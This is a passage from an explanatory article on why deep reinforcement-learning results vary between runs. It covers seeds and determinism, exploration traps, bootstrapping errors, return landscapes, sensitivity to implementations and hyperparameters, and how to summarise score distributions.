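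This spread is much smaller than some of those in Breakout, but the task, algorithm and training length all differ. The figure also excludes any variation that changing the environment seed would have added.

### What determinism is good for

In both experiments, controlling all the random sources reduced the spread between runs to exactly zero. The software was therefore deterministic under these controls, but the result doesn't measure the reliability of DQN or PPO, because five identical runs give no more information about an algorithm than one.

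The Breakout scores show that a repeatable result can be misleading. The deterministic program would score 146.7 every time on the same machine, but the 20 other runs on the same version of the game averaged 123.7. Because its seeds happened to be good, the repeatable score overstated DQN's average performance on that version by about 19%.

Determinism is still useful, above all for finding errors. Irpan couldn't tell whether a failed run came from a bug or an unlucky seed. If he could have repeated the failure exactly, he could have stopped the program at any point and inspected it. Determinism also lets researchers check that a code edit they believe is harmless doesn't change the result. And if a published result is a fluke, other researchers can repeat it exactly to study how it came about.

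Nagarajan and colleagues also claim that controlling even some of the sources of randomness reduces variance and so helps statistical tests. This is true of the measured variance, but it also changes what the experiment measures. If every run starts from the same weights, the scores will probably agree more closely, but their average will describe how the algorithm performs from those particular weights. Someone who trains a new agent will usually start from different weights and still face the full spread, part of which the fixed-weight experiment leaves out.

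Two runs with the same seed can differ, so counting seeds isn't quite the same as counting runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and defines its statistics in terms of independent runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that researchers record how they ran an experiment, measure the variance, and draw conclusions that don't depend on one seed, but it doesn't ask for identical results on every GPU.

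### Three words for repeating an experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, has distinguished three terms since 2020, which *A Systematic Literature Review of Empiricism and Norms of Reporting* (2021) quotes:

- Repeatability: the same team gets the result again with the same experimental setup.
- Reproducibility: a different team gets it with the same setup.
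- Replicability: a different team gets it with a different setup.

Many authors use "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. Until 2020 the ACM itself used the two terms the other way round, according to *Identifying Quality Mersenne Twister Streams For Parallel Stochastic Simulations* (2024). Nagarajan and colleagues, writing before the change, call an exact repetition "replicability" and use "reproducibility" for getting the same qualitative result under slightly different conditions. Donaghy and colleagues call a computation reproducible only if every digit agrees across different kinds of hardware.

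The ACM's short definitions also don't specify whether the seed is part of the setup. If it is, a second team can reproduce the drone result by getting 18.43 again. If the setup is only the configuration, the team should choose its own seeds, and a return of 17 would be well within the spread that Haridevan and colleagues measured.

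## How training enlarges small differences

Nagarajan and colleagues found that GPU rounding alone made their DQN runs on Breakout diverge. These rounding errors are around the seventh significant digit, so they change which action DQN selects only when two actions have almost equal estimated values. The paddle then moves left in one run and right in another, and the two agents collect different experience from that frame on.

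Once the runs have separated, several features of reinforcement learning make it hard for them to come back together, even though both agents play the same game for millions more frames. The agent chooses its own data, rewards can be rare, errors in value estimates feed into other value estimates, and the return can change abruptly with the network's weights.

### Self-chosen data

Suppose there are two slot machines. The better one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the worse one with probability 0.5; otherwise they pay nothing. A learner tries each machine once and from then on always plays the one with the higher average payout so far. The two first tries can turn out in four ways:

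| Better machine | Worse machine | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Pays | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | The learner plays the worse machine forever |
| Pays | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | The learner plays the better machine forever |
| Pays | Pays | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | A tie, which later plays decide |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | A tie, until one machine pays and the learner stays with it |

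In the first row, the better machine has an average of 0 and the worse one an average of 1. Later failures bring the worse machine's average down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it includes the first win. The learner therefore never returns to the better machine. In the second row the averages are swapped, so the learner stays with the better machine by luck.

More training does not move either learner to the other machine, so the gap between them grows. A learner on the better machine is about 100 points ahead of one on the worse machine after 1,000 plays, and about 1,000 points ahead after 10,000. By then, luck in the individual plays adds a standard deviation of only about 50 points. Both learners follow the same rule on the same machines, but each learner's choices determine what data it sees next. This feedback is enough to make the effect of one early draw permanent, even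 without a neural network.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, describe this trap as the classic argument that a learner needs to explore. The learner's estimate for the worse machine becomes more accurate, but it gets no new data to correct its mistake about the machine it no longer plays. The proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) covers a wider class of problems using the same combination of misleading first samples from the other options followed by steady results from a "decoy" option.

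Trying each machine more often at the start makes the trap less likely but doesn't remove it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem et al., 2023) gave upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure and reported that failures remain substantial even with many initial samples. The risk can be lower when the situation changes from round to round and rewards depend on it linearly, because varied situations can supply the information that the learner doesn't look for.

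Deep reinforcement-learning agents explore, but a random action tests much less in a long task than it does on a slot machine. A slot-machine learner that picked at random on 10% of its plays would try each machine about 500 times or more in 10,000 plays and almost certainly find the better one. For a walking robot, random changes to the torques produce slightly different versions of its current gait. A hopping robot would need a long, coordinated series of unusual actions to find out whether running is better, and random noise almost never produces one. Mania and colleagues saw simulated humanoids that hopped on one leg or walked backwards. These resemble learners that keep playing the worse machine, although the resemblance doesn't establish the cause.

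### Waiting for the first reward

Exploration is hardest when the agent gets no reward until it has completed the whole task. If an untrained policy has a probability p of reaching the reward in any one episode, the probability of finding no reward in k episodes is

(1 − p)^k

Suppose the agent must make ten correct left-or-right choices in a row to get a reward. Choosing at random, it succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. After 1,000 episodes, 38% of runs will not have found the reward, and after 3,000 episodes 5% still won't have. The luckiest 5% find it within about 50 episodes. Waiting times can therefore differ by a factor of 60 before the agent learns anything. If the experimenter stops at 1,000 episodes, more than a third of the runs will count as failures, even with no bug or bad setting.

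Chance affects results most when a task is moderately difficult. With five choices instead of ten, practically every run finds the reward within 1,000 episodes. With twenty, only about one run in a thousand finds it, and the results agree closely because nearly every run fails. A small spread between runs can therefore mean either that an algorithm is reliable or that the task is too hard for it.

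The formula assumes that p stays the same until the first success. This is roughly right, since the agent has little to learn from without rewards. But the network may still drift, for example because its untrained value estimates are not exactly zero, and the drift can make success more or less likely. After the first success, the update makes the successful actions more probable. Because the agent's actions affect what data it collects, further successes then come sooner, and runs that have not yet succeeded fall further behind.

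Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) illustrated this kind of search in *Cliff Diving*. They trained PPO on 27 tasks, including six Atari games with rare rewards. For each task, they took the best checkpoint, shifted its weights in two random directions and plotted the return at each point. Some of the plots had large flat areas, where changing the weights didn't change the return, and others had isolated spikes. In Private Eye, a wide area of zero reward lay far from a much higher peak. An agent in a flat area has no indication of which way to go. The plots show why a run may stall, but they don't show what share of real runs stall for this reason, and the formula can't give that share without a measured value of p.

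### Errors in bootstrapped targets

Once the agent receives rewards, the value network has to update its estimates for earlier states to reflect them. Bootstrapped targets carry errors back to those states too. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 10 points too high makes the target for the state before it 9.9 points too high. Ten states further back, about 90% of the original error remains.

An error can also grow. Take a value function with a single weight w, which estimates the value of state A as w and the value of state B as 2w. The agent always goes from A to B and then the episode ends. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0 and w should be 0 too. When the program updates A, its target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

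w + 0.1 × (1.98w − w) = 1.098w

The update moves the estimate towards its target, but the target moves away faster. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value. Two runs that began with w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 would now have weights of about 115 and −115.

Updates of B have the opposite effect. B's target is 0 because nothing follows it, and each update multiplies w by 0.6. If the program updates A and B equally often, the error soon disappears. It grows only if the program updates A at least six times for every update of B. A program that learned from complete, recent episodes would update both states equally often, so the error can keep growing only if the data come from elsewhere, such as a selection of stored experience in which B is rare.

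DQN adds another source of error, because its target uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 50, and each estimate independently has an even chance of being 45 or 55. The higher estimate is 55 in three cases out of four, so it averages 52.5, although neither estimate is biased on its own. The agent then uses these estimates to choose actions. If it overrates an action, it will try it, get less reward than estimated, and correct the estimate. But it may not retry an action it underrates, as with the better slot machine.

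These examples prove that bootstrapping can amplify errors and that the outcome can depend on the starting weights. This may account for much of the spread between full-size runs, but that is only a conjecture, because deep networks have many weights and many algorithms use a slowly changing target copy of the network, which weakens the feedback.

### Peaks, cliffs and fractals

The remaining mechanism involves the return landscape, which maps each setting of the network's weights to its expected return on a fixed task. Researchers picture training as a climb towards higher return.

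Training can enlarge a small difference between runs even when the optimization landscape is smooth. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one weight, θ. The policy balances a pendulum by applying a torque of θ times its angle, and it is penalized for tilting and for effort. The best value of θ is about −0.1, but a false optimum lies near 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the policy saves effort. A method that follows the slope reaches whichever optimum is on its side of the ridge between them, so two nearby starting weights on opposite sides of the ridge can lead to very different policies. The false optimum was more pronounced in longer episodes.

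Landscapes can also have cliffs. Sullivan and colleagues plotted returns along the direction of the policy gradient, which they estimated from a million time steps. On many tasks the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. A2C, an older policy-gradient method without PPO's safeguard against large changes, often went over these cliffs, while PPO avoided them. On each of the four tasks where the researchers compared seeds, the landscapes around trained policies looked very similar across 18 seeds. Different seeds therefore seem to lead to similar landscapes, but agents at different distances from a cliff can still go on to perform differently.

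A landscape can be rougher still if the robot's movements are chaotic. Take two policies whose weights differ by a tiny amount δ. Their robots start out moving almost identically, but in a chaotic system the distance between them grows roughly like δ · e^(λt), where t is the number of time steps. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. At the same time, discounting reduces the weight of a reward at step t to γ^t. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, showed that the landscape can become fractal, or jagged at every magnification, if the trajectories separate faster than the discount factor shrinks later rewards:

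λ > −log γ

At the common setting γ = 0.99, −log γ is about 0.01. The condition holds if the distance grows by more than about 1% per step, and so doubles in fewer than 69 steps.

An example shows why. Let δ be one millionth and λ be 0.1. The distance between the robots reaches full size after about 138 steps, since e^(0.1 × 138) is about a million. Until then they collect almost the same rewards. Afterwards their rewards may have nothing to do with each other, and the rewards from step 138 onwards carry 0.99¹³⁸, or 25%, of the total discounted weight. If δ is a thousand times smaller, the separation comes only 69 steps later, and 12% of the weight is still at stake. In general the possible change in return is proportional to δ^α, with

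α = −log γ / λ

In this example the exponent α is about 0.1. A smooth function has an exponent of 1, so halving the change in the weights roughly halves the effect. With an exponent below 1, the landscape may have no slope for a gradient method to follow.

The theorem sets an upper limit on how jagged the return can be, and any particular return may be smoother. Wang and colleagues give one example that reaches the limit, but also note that if every state gives the same reward, the return doesn't vary with the weights, however chaotic the movements are. The fractal case also requires episodes that never end. With finite episodes, smooth physics and a smooth policy, the return is a smooth function of the weights, though it may be so steep that an ordinary update jumps across many of its ups and downs.

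They tested the idea on three simulated systems by adding noise of different sizes to the weights of untrained policies. On a smooth landscape, the variance of the return falls with the square of the noise size, which gives a slope of 2 on a log-log plot. The slope was 1.98 for a single pendulum, which isn't chaotic. For the acrobot, a chaotic pendulum with two links, the results corresponded to α ≈ 0.43. The slope for Hopper was also far below 2.

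Trained policies can be chaotic too. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The exponents were positive for every algorithm they tried on the walker and cheetah tasks. They were negative for SAC on three simpler tasks, where small disturbances died out. When the agent took no actions, the exponent was 0 on every task, so the chaos came from the learned behaviour. In one test, tilting a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps. The fractal condition requires an exponent above 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so a positive exponent may not meet it.

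In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), Wang, Herbert and Gao offered an explanation for why policy-gradient methods work even on landscapes that have no slope. Because the policy picks its actions partly at random, the algorithm effectively climbs a blurred landscape, averaged over nearby actions, which does have a slope. This requires the right amount of randomness. They trained Hopper to stand at four noise levels, with five seeds each. Training succeeded with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, but not with 0.005, which left the landscape too jagged, or with 5, which blurred away the solution. After successful training at 0.05, the landscape around the final policy was smooth, so an agent can climb out of jagged terrain.

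### A thousand updates from the same weights

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how much a typical update changes the return, which can't be derived from theory. They trained PPO, SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) on simulated robots, with 20 seeds each, and saved ten checkpoints from every run, for a total of 600 policies. From each policy's saved weights they made 1,000 copies, each updated once on a different batch of data. They then ran every copy from the same starting position, in a deterministic simulator and with no random actions, so any differences in return between copies of the same policy came from the batch used for the update.

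For some policies, up to about 10% of these updates cut the return to less than half of its most common value. Other policies with the same average return hardly ever failed in this way. A run's final score can thus depend on where training happens to stop. If a policy fails after one update in ten, then one in ten runs that stop one update after reaching it will end with less than half of the usual score.

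Rahn and colleagues found that the failures were sudden. Successful and failing copies of the same TD3 policies collected rewards at almost the same rate until the failing copy made a misstep. On Walker2d the robot fell and the episode ended. On HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. The updates had changed the robot's movements slightly without making it worse at walking in general, but its gait had little margin for error.

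This sensitivity doesn't seem to come from the reinforcement-learning update. The same group trained new networks to imitate TD3 policies by supervised learning. The imitators earned similar returns, and a further update caused large drops in return about as often as it did for the originals. The training method can still matter, however. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large random changes to a policy's weights could be before half of the changed copies failed to solve the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which learn by testing randomly altered weights, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies, depending on the threshold. On Atari games, Rahn and colleagues again found that single PPO updates could change the score considerably, but the score distributions often lacked the long tail of failures seen with walking robots.

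A drop in return after one update need not last. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies from the same run, some more than 100,000 updates apart, and tested networks with weights on the straight line between them. Returns rarely collapsed along that line. When they modified TD3 to test each proposed update in simulation and reject harmful ones, the policies became less prone to sudden failure within 40 updates. Policies that a small update can ruin therefore often lie close to more stable ones, with no large drop in return between them.

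The return collapsed far more often between policies from different runs. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in its own family of behaviours. If so, the early random draws determine which family a run ends up in, and later training rarely changes it. This is still a conjecture, and the collapses have another possible explanation. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions generally produces a network that behaves differently and is often useless. Two runs could therefore learn the same gait, and the return could still collapse between them.

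Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, connected these landscapes to the value network. PPO relies on value estimates to compute advantages, so its updates may be poorly aimed if the estimates don't follow the changes in return. On each of four simulated robots they made 10,000 single updates from a PPO policy and compared the resulting returns with the value network's estimates. They also measured how widely the returns varied after single updates, averaged over ten seeds:

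| Task | Correlation between value estimates and returns | Standard deviation of returns after one update |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 |

On Walker2D, a correlation of 0.20 means that the value estimates account for only about 4% of the variance in returns. Walker2D also has by far the largest spread, which fits the hypothesis of Jabs and colleagues that a poor match between value estimates and returns makes PPO unstable. The other tasks fit less well. Ant has the smallest spread but only a middling correlation, and HalfCheetah has the best correlation but a larger spread than Ant or Hopper. These spreads are not directly comparable, however, because the typical size of the returns differs between tasks. Jabs and colleagues also found that a modified PPO, which penalises lopsided or heavy-tailed value estimates,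 narrowed the spread on the three tasks with weaker correlations but not on HalfCheetah. This agrees with their hypothesis, but the link between poor value estimates and unstable updates is still tentative because they tested only four tasks.

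## Sensitivity to hyperparameters and to code

Since rounding errors alone can make two runs diverge, a tiny change to the configuration should do the same. Changing the learning rate in its seventh digit would probably change the final score, just as a new seed would, without making the algorithm any better or worse. A larger change also alters the course of the run, but it can shift the whole distribution of results too, which a new seed can't do. Every run may then tend to score higher, or a larger share of runs may fail. Experimenters also choose a learning rate for its effect, whereas they choose a seed arbitrarily.

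If a researcher trains one agent at each of two learning rates, the difference in their scores reflects both the effect of the learning rate and random variation between runs. Only repeated runs at each rate can separate the two. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats each hyperparameter value as a separate algorithm that needs several runs.

### Network size, reward scale and codebase

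Henderson and colleagues split ten identical TRPO runs into two groups. They also changed parts of the configuration one at a time, with five runs per setting, and reported means and standard errors after two million time steps.

PPO on Hopper scored 2,790 ± 62 with a policy network of two hidden layers of 64 units each, but only 61 ± 33 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Multiplying these standard errors by √5 gives standard deviations of about 140 and 70 points, so chance can't explain a gap of more than 2,700. The larger network can also score well on Hopper, since TRPO's original code reached 2,980 ± 35 with it. But in PPO, each update changed the action probabilities about 34 times as much on average with the larger network as with the smaller one, measured by KL divergence. Henderson and colleagues suggest that such a network may need a different learning rate or clipping range.

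In the same experiments, DDPG on HalfCheetah scored 5,579 ± 354 with the larger policy network and 4,198 ± 606 with the smaller one. A t-test on these figures gives p of about 0.09 for the 1,381-point difference, so five runs per setting aren't enough to tell whether the larger network is better.

Results also depended on whose code ran the algorithm. Henderson and colleagues compared three public versions of TRPO using the same network sizes:

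| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, the original code clearly beat both rllab and Baselines, and the difference between those two could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). On Hopper, Baselines did as well as the original code, and rllab did much worse. Part of the difference comes from a documented design choice, because the rllab version estimated values with a linear function while the other two used a neural network.

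Even the scale of the reward can affect results. Researchers who use DDPG often multiply all rewards by a constant such as 0.1. This leaves the best policy the same but changes the size of the value network's targets and therefore of its updates. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. The effect differed between tasks, and it also changed when Henderson and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

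### What the code adds to the algorithm

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the source of such differences in the standard code for PPO. They found nine additions that the paper introducing PPO had left out or barely described. For example, the program divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, cuts off extreme observations, and on some tasks lowers the learning rate during training. None of these is specific to PPO, so they could remove them from PPO and add similar ones to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each of the resulting averages, shown here with 95% confidence intervals:

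| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 (3,157 to 3,426) | 2,513 (2,391 to 2,632) | 806 (785 to 827) |
| PPO without | 2,735 (2,602 to 2,866) | 2,142 (2,008 to 2,279) | 674 (656 to 695) |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 (2,976 to 3,126) | 2,466 (2,381 to 2,549) | 1,030 (979 to 1,083) |
| TRPO without | 2,791 (2,709 to 2,873) | 2,043 (1,948 to 2,136) | 586 (576 to 596) |

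On Hopper, the additions raised PPO's score by 371 points and TRPO's by 423. Switching from TRPO to PPO raised the score by only 99 points without the additions and 47 with them. A researcher who compared standard PPO with plain TRPO would have found a gap of 470 points and credited it to the new algorithm, although most of it came from the additions.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are the same, but their figures don't fully support this. On Humanoid, TRPO with additions beat PPO with additions by 224 points, and the intervals are far apart. On Walker2d, PPO with additions beat TRPO with additions, and the intervals again don't overlap. The algorithm therefore had some effect, though usually a smaller one than the additions.

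Five runs per version would probably have been too few to detect even the effect of the additions. If each Hopper average came from exactly 80 runs, the widths of the intervals imply standard deviations of about 550 and 620 points for PPO with and without the additions. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference would be about 370 points, as large as the difference itself. The weaker version would have the higher average in about one comparison in six.

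### Five programs called PPO

Many researchers nevertheless take a standard algorithm from whichever library is convenient. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers that did so and tested whether it was safe. They gave the PPO implementations from five libraries the same hyperparameters and trained each one five times on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs.

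Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored higher than a professional human player, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their discrepancy to a misleading code example, so this part of the gap comes more from how a user would set up the program than from a subtle difference in the algorithm.

The three better programs scored about equally across all games but differed significantly in nine of them. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2,088,141 points, more than twice as many as either of the others, because Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL by default cut off episodes at 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, while Baselines let them run longer. When Hundal and colleagues imposed the same limit on Baselines, its average fell to 848,218, and the differences in Atlantis and two other games were no longer significant.

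Some of the other differences may be due to chance. In 56 tests at the 5% level, about three will be significant even if the programs are equivalent. Only four of the nine p-values remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, and the episode limit accounts for two of those four. But the gap in ChopperCommand is too large to dismiss as chance. Baselines averaged 841 points, and the other two programs averaged 5,519 and 6,057.

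Hundal and colleagues then used a different library's DDPG code to repeat three experiments in which Islam and colleagues had looked for the best DDPG settings on HalfCheetah. The published advice on batch size still applied, but the recommended network no longer did better than a smaller one, nor did the recommended reward scale do better than the alternatives. Hundal and colleagues attribute these two changes to the code. However, they trained only five agents per setting and compared them with published results that also came from a limited number of runs. The new seeds could also have changed the conclusions, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the code.

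### Tuning on lucky seeds

Researchers rarely know good hyperparameters in advance, so they try several settings and keep the one that scores best. If each setting gets only one run, the winner may simply have had a lucky seed. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) examined how serious this problem is by varying 7 to 11 hyperparameters of PPO, DQN and SAC on a range of tasks, with five seeds per setting.

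Nearly every hyperparameter affected performance. The worst value came within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of 126 combinations of hyperparameter, algorithm and task. Neighbouring values were much harder to tell apart, because their results usually overlapped. The spread between seeds tended to be largest for settings with middling performance, and some of the highest single scores came from unstable settings with a low median. Researchers who pick the setting with the highest score on one seed can easily choose one of these unstable settings.

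*RE-SAC* (2026) tests a variant of SAC built on an ensemble of networks. At one setting, the mean return on Ant over five seeds was 2,621 with a standard deviation of 5,262, which is roughly what one run near 13,000 and four near zero would produce. Several other settings produced returns above 20,000 with some seeds and close to zero with others.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the effect on tuning. A researcher tries ten settings and keeps the one with the highest average over the tuning seeds. One setting is reliable and scores 2,000 in every run. Each of the other nine has a 30% chance of scoring 3,000 in a run and otherwise scores 400, so its true mean is only 1,180. With one seed per setting, the researcher keeps the reliable setting only if all nine others score 400, which has a probability of 0.7⁹, or 4%. With three seeds, an unreliable setting that scores 3,000 in two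 of its three runs averages 2,133, which is still higher than the reliable setting's average.

| Tuning seeds per setting | Chance of choosing an unreliable setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |

The researcher who tuned on one seed will usually report 3,000 for a setting that averages 1,180. The score is too high, as it is when a paper reports only its best runs, but here the researcher has also discarded the better setting. Tuning on more seeds makes this mistake less likely but requires more runs (100 for the last row). Runs with new seeds can reveal the mistake, but the tuning scores can't, however many seeds were used, because the researcher chose the setting for its scores on those seeds.

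Eimer and colleagues made this check and found large gaps. They tuned PPO to swing up the acrobot, a two-link pendulum, using DEHB, an automatic search method that tries many settings in short runs and continues the most promising ones. Scores are returns with the sign flipped, so lower is better. With one tuning seed, the settings DEHB chose averaged 70.6 in tuning but 341.3 on ten new seeds. Random search, which tries settings at random and keeps the best, averaged 77.8 in tuning and 136.8 on new seeds.

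Tuning on more seeds didn't reliably help. With three seeds instead of one, random search improved to 98.8 on the test seeds, but DEHB worsened to 381.1. With five, DEHB's settings averaged 79.3 in tuning and 465.1 in testing. Lucky selection can hardly explain this last gap. In Acrobot, the agent loses one point per step and the episode stops after 500 steps, so an average of 465 means that nearly every test run failed. A setting that bad would almost never do well on all five tuning seeds, so some other difference between the tuning and test runs probably contributed.

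A comparison is unfair if the new method's score comes from the seeds it was tuned on and the old method's score comes from new seeds. Eimer and colleagues recommend choosing two separate sets of seeds beforehand, tuning every method on the first set with the same budget, and reporting only results on the second. Papers should list both sets. Mania and colleagues had given similar advice after their failures on Walker2d.

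Giving each algorithm the same tuning budget matters as much as using separate seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from fixed datasets without gathering new experience. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ outscored another, IQL, when both used their authors' recommended settings or the closest available ones, but IQL scored higher after both were thoroughly tuned.

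### Measuring sensitivity to hyperparameters

An algorithm that does well only after fresh tuning on every task is less useful than its best scores suggest. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a number for this. They first rescale the scores on each task so that 0 and 1 correspond to the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results there. Sensitivity is then

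(mean over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best mean score of any one setting)

Suppose there are two tasks and two settings, with these rescaled scores:

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With separate tuning, task 1 uses A and task 2 uses B, for a mean score of 0.9. The best single setting for both tasks is B, with a mean of 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.2, which is the performance gained by tuning each task separately. A companion measure is the number of hyperparameters that need separate tuning to keep 95% of the fully tuned score.

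Both terms of the formula involve a maximum, so luck can distort them as it distorts tuning. Luck inflates the first term more because that term can use a different lucky setting for each task. An algorithm would therefore appear sensitive even if all its settings were equally good. Assuming normally distributed scores, 625 such settings, five tasks and a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, the false sensitivity would be about 0.15 with five runs per setting and about 0.02 with 200.

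Adkins and colleagues tested PPO and six variants of it on five simulated robots. For each algorithm and robot, they ran 625 hyperparameter settings 200 times each, more than 4.3 million runs in total, and bootstrapped confidence intervals for the results. The variants rescale PPO's observations, value targets or advantages, which many researchers expected to make tuning easier. No variant clearly both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Rescaling the advantages improved the tuned scores but made PPO more dependent on tuning.

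Averaging over 200 runs removes most of the effect of chance, but it hides how much scores vary between runs. A setting that scores 0.5 every time counts the same as one that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Adkins and colleagues also dropped any setting that diverged (its numbers grew out of control) in more than 10% of runs, and they left the remaining diverged runs out of the averages, so their measure omits some failures that a user would encounter.

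*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measures variance between seeds separately from variation across hyperparameter settings. It calculates the variance between seeds for each setting, then averages it over all settings. For agents that learned to reach goals from fixed datasets, this average was between about 0.001 and 0.006, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in success rate. These differences between seeds were too small to explain the main differences between algorithms. For two of the four algorithms, settings with higher success rates often also varied more between seeds, so choosing a setting by its mean success rate can increase that variation.

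Changing the configuration can also affect consistency across tasks. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) compares two versions of PPO that differ only in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Each version trained on 80 artificial control problems whose best possible score was known. The variance of the shortfall from that score was 2.6 times as large with one optimiser as with the other (p ≈ 0.00002). This variance is across problems, so it doesn't show which optimiser would give more consistent results across repeated runs on a single problem.

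## How results spread over many runs, and how to measure the spread

Most of the experiments described so far used between three and ten runs per configuration. That is enough to show that results vary, but too few to show whether runs usually cluster around the average or split into successes and failures. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 runs per task to see the shape of the distribution.

They tested PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, 11 from MuJoCo and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite, for a total of 11,800 runs. Each PPO run lasted ten million time steps and each SAC run one million. Each run's score was its average return over all of training.

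### The shape of a hundred runs

Some of the distributions were roughly normal, some had a single peak with a long tail on one side, and some had two peaks. PPO's scores had two peaks on pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. About 30% of the runs failed and scored close to 0, while the others formed a separate group. With 30 failures in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 21% to 40%, much narrower than the interval for Irpan's three failures in ten.

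Tanaka and Mahmood checked each distribution with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the distributions were indistinguishable from normal at the 5% level. The other 68% did not necessarily split into successes and failures, because with 100 runs the test can also detect a fairly mild skew. Passing the test doesn't prove that a distribution is normal.

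The shape of the distribution affects how well the mean and standard deviation summarise the results. If scores are normally distributed, these two numbers describe the distribution completely. About two thirds of runs lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% lie within two. For other shapes, these proportions can be badly wrong.

### The standard deviation with two peaks

An invented example shows how wrong. Suppose that 100 runs on a task scored from 0 to 1,000 produce 70 scores of 800 and 30 scores of 0. The mean is 560. Each successful run is 240 points above it and each failed run 560 points below, so the variance is

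0.7 × 240² + 0.3 × 560² = 134,400

and the standard deviation is the square root of this, about 367. (Dividing by one less than the number of runs, as in the first section, gives 368.) The standard error is 367 / √100, or about 37.

Reporting this result as "560 ± 37" would seem to mean that the algorithm reliably scores between 523 and 597, although no run scored anywhere near that range. One standard deviation around the mean spans 193 to 927, which excludes every failure and extends above the highest score in the sample. Two standard deviations span −173 to 1,293, which includes the failures but extends beyond both ends of the scale. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, would be 720, because it drops 25 of the 30 failures.

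Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in their real data. On pendulum-swingup, the range within one standard deviation of PPO's mean excluded the failed runs. On a task with a skewed distribution, it covered the peak but left out much of the long tail.

Learning curves have this problem at every time step. Papers usually plot the mean over all runs with a shaded band for the standard error or standard deviation. In the example, the mean curve would rise to 560, although no individual run followed that curve. Tanaka and Mahmood instead draw all the runs faintly and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Each highlighted line is a real run, so readers can see whether a bad run never started learning or learned and then collapsed.

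### Min-max IPR-90

As a single number for the spread, Tanaka and Mahmood propose the min-max IPR-90, where IPR stands for inter-percentile range:

(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score)

In the example, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 800, so the min-max IPR-90 is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. The range from 0 to 800 covers both groups of runs, while one standard deviation around the mean does not.

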